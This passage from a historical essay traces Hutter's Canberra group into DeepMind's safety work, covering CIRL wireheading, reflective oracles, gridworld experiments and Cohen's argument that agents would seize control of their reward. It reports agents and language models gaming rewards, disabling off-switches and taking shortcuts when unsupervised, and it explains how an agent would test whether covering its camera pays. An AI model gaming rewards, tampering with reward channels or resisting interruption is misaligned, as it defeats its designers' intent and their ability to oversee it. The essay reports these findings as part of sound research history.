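They also took their list of unsolved problems partly from Soares's report. They asked whether their agent would accept correction, whether it might learn a wrong goal that happened to fit its training, and whether it could still find its goal in the world after changing its model of the world. They proved nothing about these questions, and the one-step model in their paper is too simple to express most of them.

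### A counterexample that went to the forum

Everitt's forum post *CIRL Wireheading* previewed the 2017 paper, which was then due to appear at IJCAI, a major AI conference. The post shows how a sensor that misreads a person's actions can mislead an agent that uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), as in the paper's two-state example. Everitt writes that he developed the example with Victoria Krakovna for the paper. He refers to the attention CIRL received "last year", which dates the post to 2017.

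Everitt and colleagues write that the disagreement over whether CIRL agents can wirehead came from informal discussions among safety researchers at conferences.

The August 2017 version of the paper fixed a problem in the post's example. In the post, the agent knows how likely each of the person's actions is to move them from one state to the other. Suppose the action for staying always works and the action for leaving works half the time. If the sensor reports "staying" whenever the person tries to leave, the agent will see them "stay" and yet leave half the time. It knows this is impossible, so it could discover the fault. If both actions had the same chance of working, the person's choice would reveal no preference and the agent would have no reason to be misled. The later version makes the probability unknown, so a working sensor and a faulty one can explain exactly the same observations.

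The post also suggests that an agent could wait for several sources of evidence before it trusts a reward estimate, but notes that a cluster of states could still all give the same false information. The paper's theorem on decoupled feedback turns this suggestion into an exact condition.

Commenters questioned the assumptions. One asked why the example needed a faulty sensor, when an agent might just as easily mistake a simple automated system for the person's own choice. Everitt replied that people who act irrationally because of drugs or propaganda could be modelled in much the same way. He preferred the sensor because he wanted to show an agent wireheading itself without assuming an irrational human. The objection is still relevant to a limit of the theorem, since a person who makes the same mistake everywhere will mislead every observer.

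### Kosoy's cautious advisor

Kosoy proposed that an agent could learn both its goal and how to avoid traps by sometimes letting an advisor act. Her advisor was a soft-maximiser, which usually picks good actions but gives every action some chance. Everitt objected that such an advisor must sometimes fall into a trap. If that happens with a fixed probability, the agent's expected regret grows in proportion to time, so he asked in what sense the agent could still be guaranteed most of the available value.

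The answer depends on how the advisor's caution changes with the stakes. A soft-maximiser weights each action by $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the action's value and $\beta$ sets how strongly the advisor prefers better actions. Between a safe action and a trap that costs $D$ more, it picks the trap with probability

$$\frac{e^{-\beta D}}{1+e^{-\beta D}}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, this probability is about 27% when the loss from the trap is 10 and about 0.005% when it is 100. An agent that looks further ahead has more to lose in a trap, and the probability falls exponentially as the loss grows. Even if the advisor faces such a choice at each of 100 steps, the total risk with a loss of 100 is only about 0.5%. As Everitt said, the advisor always has some chance of choosing the trap, but the expected loss can still approach zero as the horizon lengthens. He had accepted earlier in the exchange that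 an advisor who becomes more careful as the potential loss grows "makes sense".

He also asked why the agent wouldn't let the advisor choose every time. If any action might carry an infinite penalty, however improbable, asking the advisor is always better, no matter how much reward the agent loses by asking. Everitt suggested that the agent's prior would need information about which states are risky.

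Kosoy later developed her forum idea into a paper with a regret bound for agents of this kind. Cohen, Hutter and their co-authors then studied mentored agents in AIXI's wider class of environments. Everitt did not co-write their papers, and his exchange with Kosoy is weak evidence that the forum led Hutter's group to the subject.

### Decision theory over many steps

Everitt, Leike and Hutter's *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) took up a favourite topic of LessWrong, which philosophers had argued about since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In that problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

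Let $s$ be a hidden state, here whether the closed box is full. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own action $a$ as evidence about $s$, while causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention that leaves the probability of $s$ unchanged:

$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,P(e\mid s,a),\qquad P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_s P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a).$$

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one. The causal agent reasons that the second box adds $1,000 whatever the first contains, so it takes both.

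AIXI doesn't have to choose between causal and evidential decision theory, because its model puts the agent outside the world. Nothing hidden in the environment can influence both its action and the outcome, so the two theories give the same result. They can differ once the agent is part of the world and someone can scan or predict it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter asked how such an agent should act under each theory when it acts repeatedly.

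They found that causal decision theory has one natural extension and evidential decision theory has two. An evidential agent can treat only its next action as evidence, or also the policy it intends to follow afterwards. A causal agent doesn't have this choice, because a future action set by intervention carries no information about the present.

One of their examples involves a parasite that makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Suppose that half of all agents are infected, and that 90% of infected agents and 10% of the others would pet a kitten. Illness counts as a loss of 10, the doctor charges 3, and kittens are rare.

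| Agent | What counts as evidence of infection | Estimated risk at the start | Sees the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | Its next action | 50% | Yes |
| Policy-evidential | Its next action and its plan never to pet a kitten | 10% | No |
| Causal | Neither | 50% | Yes |

The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet the kitten and reasons that an agent with this plan is probably healthy, so its expected loss from illness is 1 and the doctor isn't worth the fee. The action-evidential agent, if untreated, will also refuse to pet a kitten, but it doesn't count this as evidence that it is healthy until it meets one, so its expected loss is close to 5. The causal agent pays the doctor and would pet the kitten with or without treatment.

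The paper probably began at a MIRIx workshop, since Leike ran the workshops and co-wrote it, and Everitt later shared it on the forum. Its subject overlaps with MIRI's research agenda, but its three formulas cover only the two decision theories that philosophers already recognised. Yudkowsky had proposed a third, timeless decision theory, in 2010, and writers on LessWrong were exploring others, but these were harder to state as equations.

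Everitt also followed the forum's work on programs that can read one another's code. He asked whether FairBot, a program that cooperates when it can prove its opponent will cooperate with it, could be defined directly as a logical formula. In their 2018 literature review, Everitt, Lea and Hutter cite some of this research when describing an exception to goal preservation. An agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

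### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

The most substantial joint result with MIRI concerns agents that have to predict one another. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategy the other uses, a condition they called a grain of truth. It is hard to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who reason about that same class.

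AIXI fails this requirement because its prior leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI. Adding those worlds to the class covered by the prior doesn't help, because an agent that reasons about the larger class is harder to compute, and worlds containing that agent again fall outside the class.

MIRI researchers supplied the tool for stopping this regress. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. The question $(T,x,p)$ asks whether program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle $O$ must satisfy two conditions:

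$$P_T(1\mid x)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=1,\qquad P_T(0\mid x)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=0.$$

If neither condition applies, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it avoid paradoxes. For example, a program might ask whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which violates neither condition. A fixed-point theorem, similar to the one Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees that the oracle can answer all such questions consistently at once.

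Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Taylor and Fallenstein were MIRI researchers who had helped introduce reflective oracles the year before. The construction works roughly as follows:

1. Take as the class every policy that a program with access to the oracle can compute. This includes all ordinary computable policies.
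2. Suppose an agent is choosing between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ are between 0 and 1. Write a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12\big(1+V(\alpha)-V(\beta)\big)$.
3. Ask the oracle whether this probability is above one half. If the values are 0.6 and 0.4, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle must say yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If $\beta$ is better, the oracle must say no.
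4. The agent has now found its best action by consulting the oracle, so its own policy belongs to the class it was reasoning about.

When the two actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and in some games it must. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so a predictable player will lose. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Each is then indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle's random answers produce this even mix.

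Leike and his co-authors proved that at least one oracle of this kind is limit computable, which AIXI is not, even though such oracles sound less practical than AIXI. The oracle also fills in the missing probability of programs that never halt. Martin and colleagues had interpreted that missing probability as the possibility of the agent's death, which agents with the oracle therefore don't face.

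A grain of truth guarantees that an agent will predict the other players well, but the agent may still play badly. In an unknown environment, a Bayesian agent with a dogmatic prior can refuse to try anything new, and two such agents can stay in a bad arrangement indefinitely. Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this. Leike and his co-authors proved that agents using it over the new class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable multi-agent environment. The equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as when both players in a prisoner's dilemma keep defecting. The theorem also assumes that all the agents consult the same oracle, and agents built by rival developers would have no obvious way to arrange that.

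The result became the last main chapter of Leike's thesis, and work on reflective oracles continued on the forum. In 2018 MIRI listed a write-up on a resource-limited version among its updates. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor returned to the problem in 2025 with *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They recast the result for game theorists and added convergence results for players who know the repeated game they are in. They also applied the construction to agents that predict their own future actions instead of planning them. This removes AIXI's awkward assumption that it will always choose perfectly later on.

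Among the Canberra group's results, the evidence of MIRI influence is strongest for this one, because MIRI researchers invented the tool and helped write the proof, although the problem came from economics.

### A prize for a technical report

In 2018 the forum community rewarded the Canberra group. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *From Announcement*, had reported more than 40 entries to the first round of their AI Alignment Prize and tripled the planned awards from $5,000 to $15,000. The second round drew 37 entries, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the $5,000 first prize to Everitt and Hutter for their report on the alignment problem. *Announcement* praised the report as a detailed and rigorous account of possible sources of misalignment that brought together a lot of earlier work. Armstrong and Kosoy won smaller prizes in the same round.

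One commenter saw no point in rewarding a 67-page paper that was already under way if the prize was meant to stimulate work that would not otherwise exist. Someone who was evidently Paul Christiano, who funded the prize, replied that good alignment research should be funded consistently, and that if judges tried to reward only work prompted by the prize, every winner would have to pretend that theirs had been. That seems right, but polished academic entries may have put off newcomers. A commenter on the fourth round's *Announcement* suggested that newcomers had become discouraged because they couldn't hope to match the winners, and recalled feeling this way in round two.

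The announcement also brought the report a set of technical comments, some of them sharp:

- The report measured misalignment by the gap between the agent's utility and the designer's. A commenter pointed out that the two could want exactly the same thing and still show a gap if one used a wider scale. If the designer rates two outcomes 1 and −1 and the agent rates them 10 and −10, for example, the average gap is 9.
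- An agent that fakes its camera image to get reward might seem to blind itself. The commenter suggested that it could build other sensors and hide the information it needs inside the faked, high-reward image.
- Decoupled feedback gives an agent more reliable data about the situations people describe to it. It can still generalise wrongly to a situation nobody has mentioned.
- Some designs compare the world with what would have happened under a default policy, such as doing nothing. If a new agent does nothing, its programmers will be confused and try to fix it, so the agent may treat their confusion as the normal state of the world.

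Everitt thanked the commenter and promised to update the draft within a few weeks. In the version dated June 22, 2018, Everitt and Hutter rescale both utility functions before comparing them, which reduces the gap in the first example to 0. The comment probably prompted the change. No rescaling could fix the problem of unfamiliar situations, which was much harder.

The report was slow to attract attention on the forums. Rohin Shah eventually summarised it as a highlight of the Alignment Newsletter, after admitting that he had forgotten about it for quite a while.

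### Demski's easy and hard problems

By the time Everitt and Hutter finished their 2019 paper on reward tampering, forum writers had their own terms for the same problems. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski of MIRI used "the easy problem of wireheading" for the incentive that ordinary reinforcement learners, including AIXI, have to hack whatever gives them reward. An observation-utility agent solves this problem the same way current-reward-function optimisation does. In the hard problem, nobody can write down the utility function, so the agent has to learn it from people without manipulating them.

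When a reader pointed out the overlap, Everitt agreed that the paper should have mentioned it and supplied the correspondence.

| Demski's term | Everitt and Hutter's term | Example from the grid of rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Tampering with the reward function | Stepping on the rock switch |
| Hard problem | Tampering with feedback | Asking the fool instead of the expert |
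| No clear equivalent | Tampering with the function's inputs | Gluing a picture of diamonds over the camera |

Demski later replied that the third kind could be divided in the same way. Computing reward from a model of the world solves the easy part, and the hard part is that no agent's model is perfect.

Demski had earlier described the group's 2016 and 2017 papers as attempts to solve the hard problem, so the forum and the academic papers influenced each other. Dewey had published the remedy for the easy problem at a conference in 2011, before Demski introduced his terms. Everitt didn't claim that the remedies in the 2019 paper were new. He told forum readers that one aim was to write down the community's "folklore", which was scattered across papers with different formalisms, so that new researchers could learn it faster. In this case, the academic contribution was to separate problems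 the forum had grouped together and show which remedy applied to each.

### What peer review changed

Everitt and his co-authors presented shorter versions of both 2016 papers at AGI-16, a conference on artificial general intelligence, and of the corrupted-reward paper at IJCAI. Conference publication made the work easier to cite, but the full versions contain much of what a critic needs. For instance, the main theorem in the paper on value reinforcement learning fails if the agent's two sets of beliefs disagree, and an appendix discusses how to make them agree.

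Some claims also became more cautious. In the long version of that paper, Everitt and Hutter call reinforcement learning a natural approach to designing goals. In the published abstract, they write that it "may seem like" one. The change is small, and it is unknown whether a referee asked for it. The long version still contains the errors in the chess example, and the published off-switch theorem has a wrong term in its formula, so review didn't guarantee that someone had checked every line.

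Forum comments were more useful than referee reports for examining assumptions. Readers asked whether the person giving feedback was rational, what the agent would do in a situation nobody had described, and why an automated scorer should be harder to manipulate than a human. A referee can accept a theorem whose premises are clearly stated, even if no real system meets them. Forum readers wanted to know whether the premises would hold for a system someone might build, though they often had no proofs of their own to offer.

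Publication also put the group alongside institutions that had written formal research agendas. In their 2018 literature review, published at IJCAI, Everitt and colleagues charted the problems each organisation was working on. For ANU, whose agenda they had to infer from the group's recent papers, they listed reward and data corruption, corrigibility, self-modification and decision theory. DeepMind's entry, taken from an agenda with Leike as first author, also included self-modification, along with reward gaming and safe exploration.

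## How the work entered DeepMind

The link between Hutter's group and DeepMind goes back to the company's founding. Shane Legg finished his thesis under Hutter in 2008, met Demis Hassabis at University College London the next year, and founded DeepMind with him and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014. By 2017 Legg was leading DeepMind's work on AI safety and overseeing much of its recruitment.

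### The people who moved

Joel Veness, another former student of Hutter's, co-wrote the 2015 paper on the deep Q-network with Legg and other DeepMind researchers. Laurent Orseau, who had described the delusion box with Mark Ring, came from outside the Canberra group but worked with the same theory. He was at DeepMind by 2016, when he and Armstrong published their work on safe interruptibility.

Leike thanked DeepMind for travel support in his 2016 thesis. Before joining DeepMind, he went to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and in the same year he wrote a workshop paper with Armstrong on learning rewards through interaction. By June 2017 he was at DeepMind, the affiliation he gave on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper presented a method for training agents on people's judgements.

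Everitt wrote the corrupted-reward paper with three DeepMind researchers while he was still a student. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., November 2017) listed him under both DeepMind and ANU the year before he completed his thesis. Tor Lattimore and Elliot Catt later worked at DeepMind too, mostly on learning theory.

Hutter was the last to join DeepMind. According to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he moved to the company in London in 2019, after postponing his PhD scholarships and a postdoctoral post in 2018. In 2026 he was a senior researcher at DeepMind and an honorary professor at ANU. Everitt and Legg were still at the company in April 2025, when they published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* with Shah, Irpan and colleagues.

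Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he helped develop InstructGPT and ChatGPT, worked on aligning GPT-4, and co-led the Superalignment team, according to *Jan Leike*, a biography from the research training programme MATS. He resigned in May 2024, and CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* reported his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, where, according to MATS, he co-leads the Alignment Science team. His exact role in late 2026 is less clear, because Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls Evan Hubinger the company's alignment science lead. The two may share the job, or Leike's role may have changed.

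In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike advised newcomers to get a doctorate in machine learning, because DeepMind's safety team was by then shortest of people with that training.

### Eight problems on small grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* turned safety problems into nine simple games for learning agents. An agent moves one square at a time on a grid of at most ten by ten squares. It loses 1 point per step and in several games gains 50 for reaching a goal. Each game restarts after at most 100 steps.

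Each game has two scores. The agent sees the reward function $R$ and learns from it. The performance function $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent, measures what the designers actually want. If $R$ and $R^*$ differ, Leike and colleagues call the game a specification problem. If they are the same but something makes a high score hard to get, they call it a robustness problem.

| Problem | What happens in the game | Where the problem or example came from |
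|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | A tile on the way to the goal stops the agent half the time, and a button disables the tile | Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper |
| Side effects | The shortest route pushes a box to a place from which the agent can't move it back | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | A toy example by Armstrong, and work with Max Harms and others at MIRI |
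| Reward gaming | A boat can collect points by going back and forth, and a bucket makes dry tomatoes look watered | Clark and Amodei's boat race, and a suggestion by Toby Ord that resembles the delusion box |
| Self-modification | Whisky gives 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves exploratory | Papers by Orseau and Ring, by Hibbard, and by Everitt and colleagues |
| Distributional shift | A bridge over lava moves by one square after training | Research on data that changes between training and use |
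| Adversaries | A friend or an enemy predicts the agent's choice and places the reward accordingly | Theory of slot-machine problems, and research on inputs designed to fool neural networks |
| Safe exploration | Water destroys the robot, which can sense its distance from the shore | Surveys of safe reinforcement learning |

The first four rows are specification problems and the rest are robustness problems. Theory about universal agents contributed to three of the problems in the table, namely interruptibility, self-modification, and reward gaming (only the tomato environment). For reward gaming, Leike and colleagues also point to two possible remedies from the Canberra paper on corrupted reward, decoupled feedback and quantilisation. But their reference list includes neither Hutter's 2005 book nor Leike's own thesis.

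The move to deep learning also changed the problems being studied. Leike's thesis was largely about worlds where an agent cannot start over after a mistake. The gridworlds are Markov decision processes that restart after every episode, so an agent that falls in the water can try again. They treat the danger as a side constraint instead: the agent must keep away from the water even while it is learning.

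The whisky game, by contrast, goes beyond the 2016 theorem on self-modification. The agent has to drink the whisky to learn its effects, and Leike and colleagues said researchers had mostly not studied this case.

### What the two agents did

The researchers trained two kinds of agent. Rainbow, an extension of the deep Q-network, learns in much the same way as Q-learning. A2C adjusts its policy directly, using data from its current behaviour. Each trained for a million steps in 20 runs per game, and the researchers discarded the worst quarter of runs because A2C was unstable.

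Both agents earned a lot of visible reward in the side-effects, absent-supervisor, boat and tomato games but scored badly on the hidden function. They took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, and they stood under the bucket instead of watering tomatoes. In the boat game, an arrow tile gives 3 points, so stepping on and off it earns $3-2=1$ point every two steps, or about 50 per episode. Completing laps earns the same, so the visible reward gives the agent no reason to go round.

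The results of the off-switch game agreed with the theory. A2C learned to press the button that disabled the interruption, while Rainbow ignored it, as Orseau and Armstrong's results predict for Q-learning. Rainbow's result required a small change to the program so that, when an interruption overrode its move, it learned from the move actually made instead of the one it had proposed.

The same feature that makes Q-learning indifferent to interruption can also make it overlook harmful changes to itself, as it does in the whisky game. Q-learning assumes that the agent will follow the best policy after a drink, which is still to walk straight to the gold, so it values the whisky as 5 extra points with no drawback. Rainbow drank it and then moved erratically. A version of Rainbow with the Sarsa rule, which takes the agent's own erratic moves into account, learned to walk around the flask.

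The agents' failures in the other robustness games were more ordinary. When the bridge over the lava moved, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5, and some agents ran straight into the lava or bumped into one wall for the whole episode. Both learned to cross the island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Against the enemy, A2C did nearly as well as possible by choosing at random. Rainbow walked into a wall until one of its built-in exploratory moves sent it left or right, but this stopped working once those moves became rare later in training.

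Leike and colleagues anticipated the complaint that hiding the real score is unfair. They replied that designers make mistakes in reward functions, and that they wanted agents to follow the spirit of an objective rather than the letter. They also noted that an agent has a reason to fix its own robustness problems, since doing so earns more reward, but no such reason to fix a faulty reward function. Specification problems therefore probably deserve priority.

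That is a fair defence of the games as illustrations, but it limits what the results can show. Any agent that maximises visible reward will fail the specification games if it learns well enough, as the researchers expected. The robustness results are more informative about the two algorithms. Passing the games wouldn't prove an agent safe either, because someone could tune an agent to these nine grids without making it safe anywhere else.

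### The same grids with language models

Training gives language models some information about what a racetrack or a tomato plant is for, so one might expect them to do better. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models the grids as text in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. The prompt described the grid, the agent and the available moves, but not the goal. Episodes lasted 50 steps.

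In the tomato game, GPT-5-mini earned 13.26 points of visible reward and only 3.41 of hidden reward. Its absent-supervisor scores also differed, at 28.09 visible and 13.39 hidden, but for a different reason. A model that always takes the shortcut loses 30 hidden points per episode and an average of 15 visible ones, which makes a gap of 15, close to the actual gap of 14.7. GPT-5-mini apparently took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, rather than only when the supervisor was absent.

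Çağatan and Zhao also count GPT-5-mini's behaviour in the boat game as reward hacking, because it got stuck going back and forth over one arrow. This is less convincing, because the behaviour earned less visible reward than driving proper laps, so it looks more like bad play. GPT-5-mini earned 9.43 points, whereas Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps and earned 24.07, close to the maximum of about 25 in 50 steps.

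Good scores could also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden function in the off-switch game, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked into the tile, stopped moving, and concluded that it had picked the object up. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Training widened the gap between the visible and hidden scores, because the models were already good enough to find a rewarding routine and settled into it before trying anything safer. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Still, the tomato result is what one would expect from Ring and Orseau's argument.

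### Learning a reward from comparisons

If the visible reward is the problem, a designer can try to learn a better one from people. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI when they worked on this with Leike, Legg and others in 2017. Their method runs three processes at once:

1. An agent acts in a game or a simulated robot body and learns to maximise the reward that a neural network predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
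3. The network adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

To connect rewards with choices, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards in each clip. If the totals are $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$, the model gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip as

$$\hat P=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}.$$

A lead of 1 point gives a probability of about 73%. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers this to about 71% and caps the probability at 95% for any lead. Without this assumption, one careless click on an obvious pair would have badly distorted the predictions.

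Contractors took between half an hour and five hours to teach most of the standard tasks, and judged less than 1% of what the agent did. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function. They also found the judging had to continue during training, because an agent would otherwise exploit the weaknesses of a fixed reward network.

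The method keeps the central idea of Dewey's value learning, inferring the reward function from evidence. It also fits the Canberra group's account of decoupled feedback, because the network can predict rewards for situations other than the agent's current one. But it replaces the prior over utility functions and the Bayesian updating with a few networks trained on different samples of the choices, and averages their predictions. It uses the networks' disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty to decide which clips to show, but choosing clips this way made performance worse on some tasks.

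The method also includes nothing like the consistency constraint. If an agent could influence the person judging it, training would reinforce whatever earned approval. The agents of 2017 could only play Atari games or move a simulated body, so they had no way to influence the judge, and the omission did no harm in the experiments.

Little of this design came from Canberra. Christiano and colleagues say that their basic approach follows earlier work by Riad Akrour and others, and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others. They describe their setting as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and claim that the new part of their work is its scale.

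### Recursive reward modelling

People can compare two clips of a backflip, but they can't easily judge a long computer program or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed that agents help people judge such things. A person first trains an agent $A_1$ on a task that people can evaluate without help. $A_1$ then helps the person evaluate $A_2$, which helps evaluate $A_3$, and so on. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, the person could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters.

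The plan assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The researchers support the second assumption with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a route through a network that visits every point once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. Adding a helper $y$ who comments on a proposal $x$ corresponds to a harder kind of question, $\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$, and each further level adds another alternation between $\exists$ and $\forall$.

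The analogy doesn't cover mistakes in the checking. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would build up from one agent to the next, and whether the proposal works depends heavily on the answer. If each level multiplied the errors it inherited by 1.5, five levels would multiply them by about 7.6. If each level halved them, only about 3% would remain after five levels.

Much more of the earlier theory survives here than in the work on preferences:

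- The formal problem is AIXI's loop without the reward. An agent maps its history to its next action, and a solution is a policy that behaves as the user intends. Leike and colleagues credit Dewey with the first formal treatment of the problem, and Everitt and Hutter with refining it.
- They separate reward gaming from reward tampering, and take their list of what an agent might tamper with from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report. For agents that plan with a model, they recommend current-reward-function optimisation, citing Everitt's thesis.
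- They warn that a correct reward function doesn't guarantee correct behaviour, and cite Orseau's and Leike and Hutter's results on Bayesian agents that stop exploring too soon.

The researchers gave up trying to prove that a design is safe. They replaced the assumptions about corruption that the no-free-lunch theorem had made necessary with the assumption that machines can learn intentions. They do prove that a suitable reward function exists, namely one that gives reward only while the agent's history belongs to the set of acceptable histories, but they concede that the proof does not show how to find it. They call reward gaming possibly the greatest weakness of the approach, and reproduce an experiment in which an agent trained against a frozen reward network earned more and more predicted reward while its real Atari score collapsed.

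They were also blunt about the limits of foundational work on mathematical models of agents, including the doctoral work of two of them, Leike's research with MIRI and Everitt's thesis. They wrote that even complete answers to its questions would leave a gap before anyone could align a real system, and that for the time being such answers were better understood as "intuition pumps". They still found the work useful, and had just taken a good part of their list of problems from it, but they no longer expected it to supply the solution.

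### DeepMind's approach in 2025

In their 2025 approach, Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. Their first defence against it is to train the model well, with AI systems helping people to supervise it. Their second defence assumes that this training has failed, so it treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

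The clearest inheritance is the use of AI in supervision. Shah and colleagues argue that people alone can't oversee a system much more capable than they are, which was also the reason for recursive reward modelling. They also warn that training a model against its monitor may teach it to hide bad behaviour, as happened in REALab. Several of them worked on MONA, so Everitt's work on incentives could influence the team's thinking independently of AIXI.

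The second defence, access controls, differs from most of the Canberra work in that it is meant to limit the damage an agent can do if it still has a motive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter tried to remove that motive. They also had arbitrarily intelligent agents in mind, while Shah and colleagues plan only for systems that might plausibly follow in the next several steps of development.

They explain that they favoured measures developers could quickly add to existing training methods because they thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Other methods might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but it was unclear whether these would be ready soon enough. Given the progress since then, the worry about time looks justified. It is a reason to work on other things first, but it doesn't show that the theorems are wrong or irrelevant.

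### How much of this came from Canberra

Authorship gives a rough measure of influence. The gridworlds paper had eight authors, three of whom Hutter had supervised. He had also supervised three of the six authors on the paper that proposed recursive reward modelling and two of the six on the preferences paper, but only two of the thirty on the 2025 paper. He did not co-author any of these papers.

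Counting authors overstates the Canberra group's influence, because the same teams drew on many other people. Victoria Krakovna co-wrote the corrupted-reward paper and later studied side effects, a problem the Canberra theses had barely touched. Pedro Ortega had worked on environments that may help or hinder an agent, which is the subject of the friend-or-foe game. He later helped Everitt with causal graphs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had no authors from Hutter's group, probably did more to set the practical agenda. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it had already discussed many of their challenges, including side effects, safe exploration and reward hacking.

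DeepMind might well have built an off-switch game and a tomato game without anyone from Canberra. Legg and Orseau were at DeepMind before Leike or Everitt and knew the theory of universal agents well, and Orseau had helped originate both the delusion box and safe interruptibility. The detailed analysis of reward tampering seems less likely to have appeared without Everitt, who developed most of it in his thesis and kept working on it at DeepMind.

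Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, came from a line of research on learning from preferences that was separate from the work on AIXI. Leike connects the two, and MATS credits him with prototyping the method at DeepMind, but he took up that work after his thesis, with collaborators at OpenAI. Hutter, who moved to DeepMind in 2019, has continued the original programme. In 2024 he gave a keynote at the Australian AI Safety Forum entitled "ASI Safety via AIXI".

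## Do results about ideal agents apply to trained models?

The usefulness of Hutter's programme for today's AI depends on how closely trained systems resemble the agents in his theorems. In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne of Oxford argued that the most advanced trained systems would probably share AIXI's tendency to seize control of its reward. Their paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, relies on six assumptions about an agent that learns from reward and is capable but not necessarily perfect. Cohen went through these assumptions in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

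### The box that displays reward

Cohen's example begins with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, which removes the problem of describing what people want. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect the reward.

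Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The reward is the number on the box in the distal model and the number the camera records in the proximal model. The two models make the same predictions until something comes between the box and the camera, so the agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which supports the proximal model. The agent then has the same reason to control the camera's view that Ring and Orseau's agent had for using the delusion box.

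The argument that an advanced agent would run this test, and that the result would be disastrous, has six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. The test is cheap.
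5. Some plan open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward, even if people objected.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it can win.

Cohen supports the first premise with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what earns points. He thinks much economically valuable work also requires an agent to learn what counts as success while doing the work.

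The next three premises together determine whether the test is worthwhile. Suppose the box shows 0.6 at every step, a covered camera would give a reward of 1 if the proximal model is right, and the agent loses 0.5 in reward by running the test. An agent that gives the proximal model a probability of 1% expects to gain $0.01\times0.4=0.004$ per remaining step, so the test is worthwhile if more than 125 steps remain. If the probability is one in a billion, more than 1.25 billion steps must remain.

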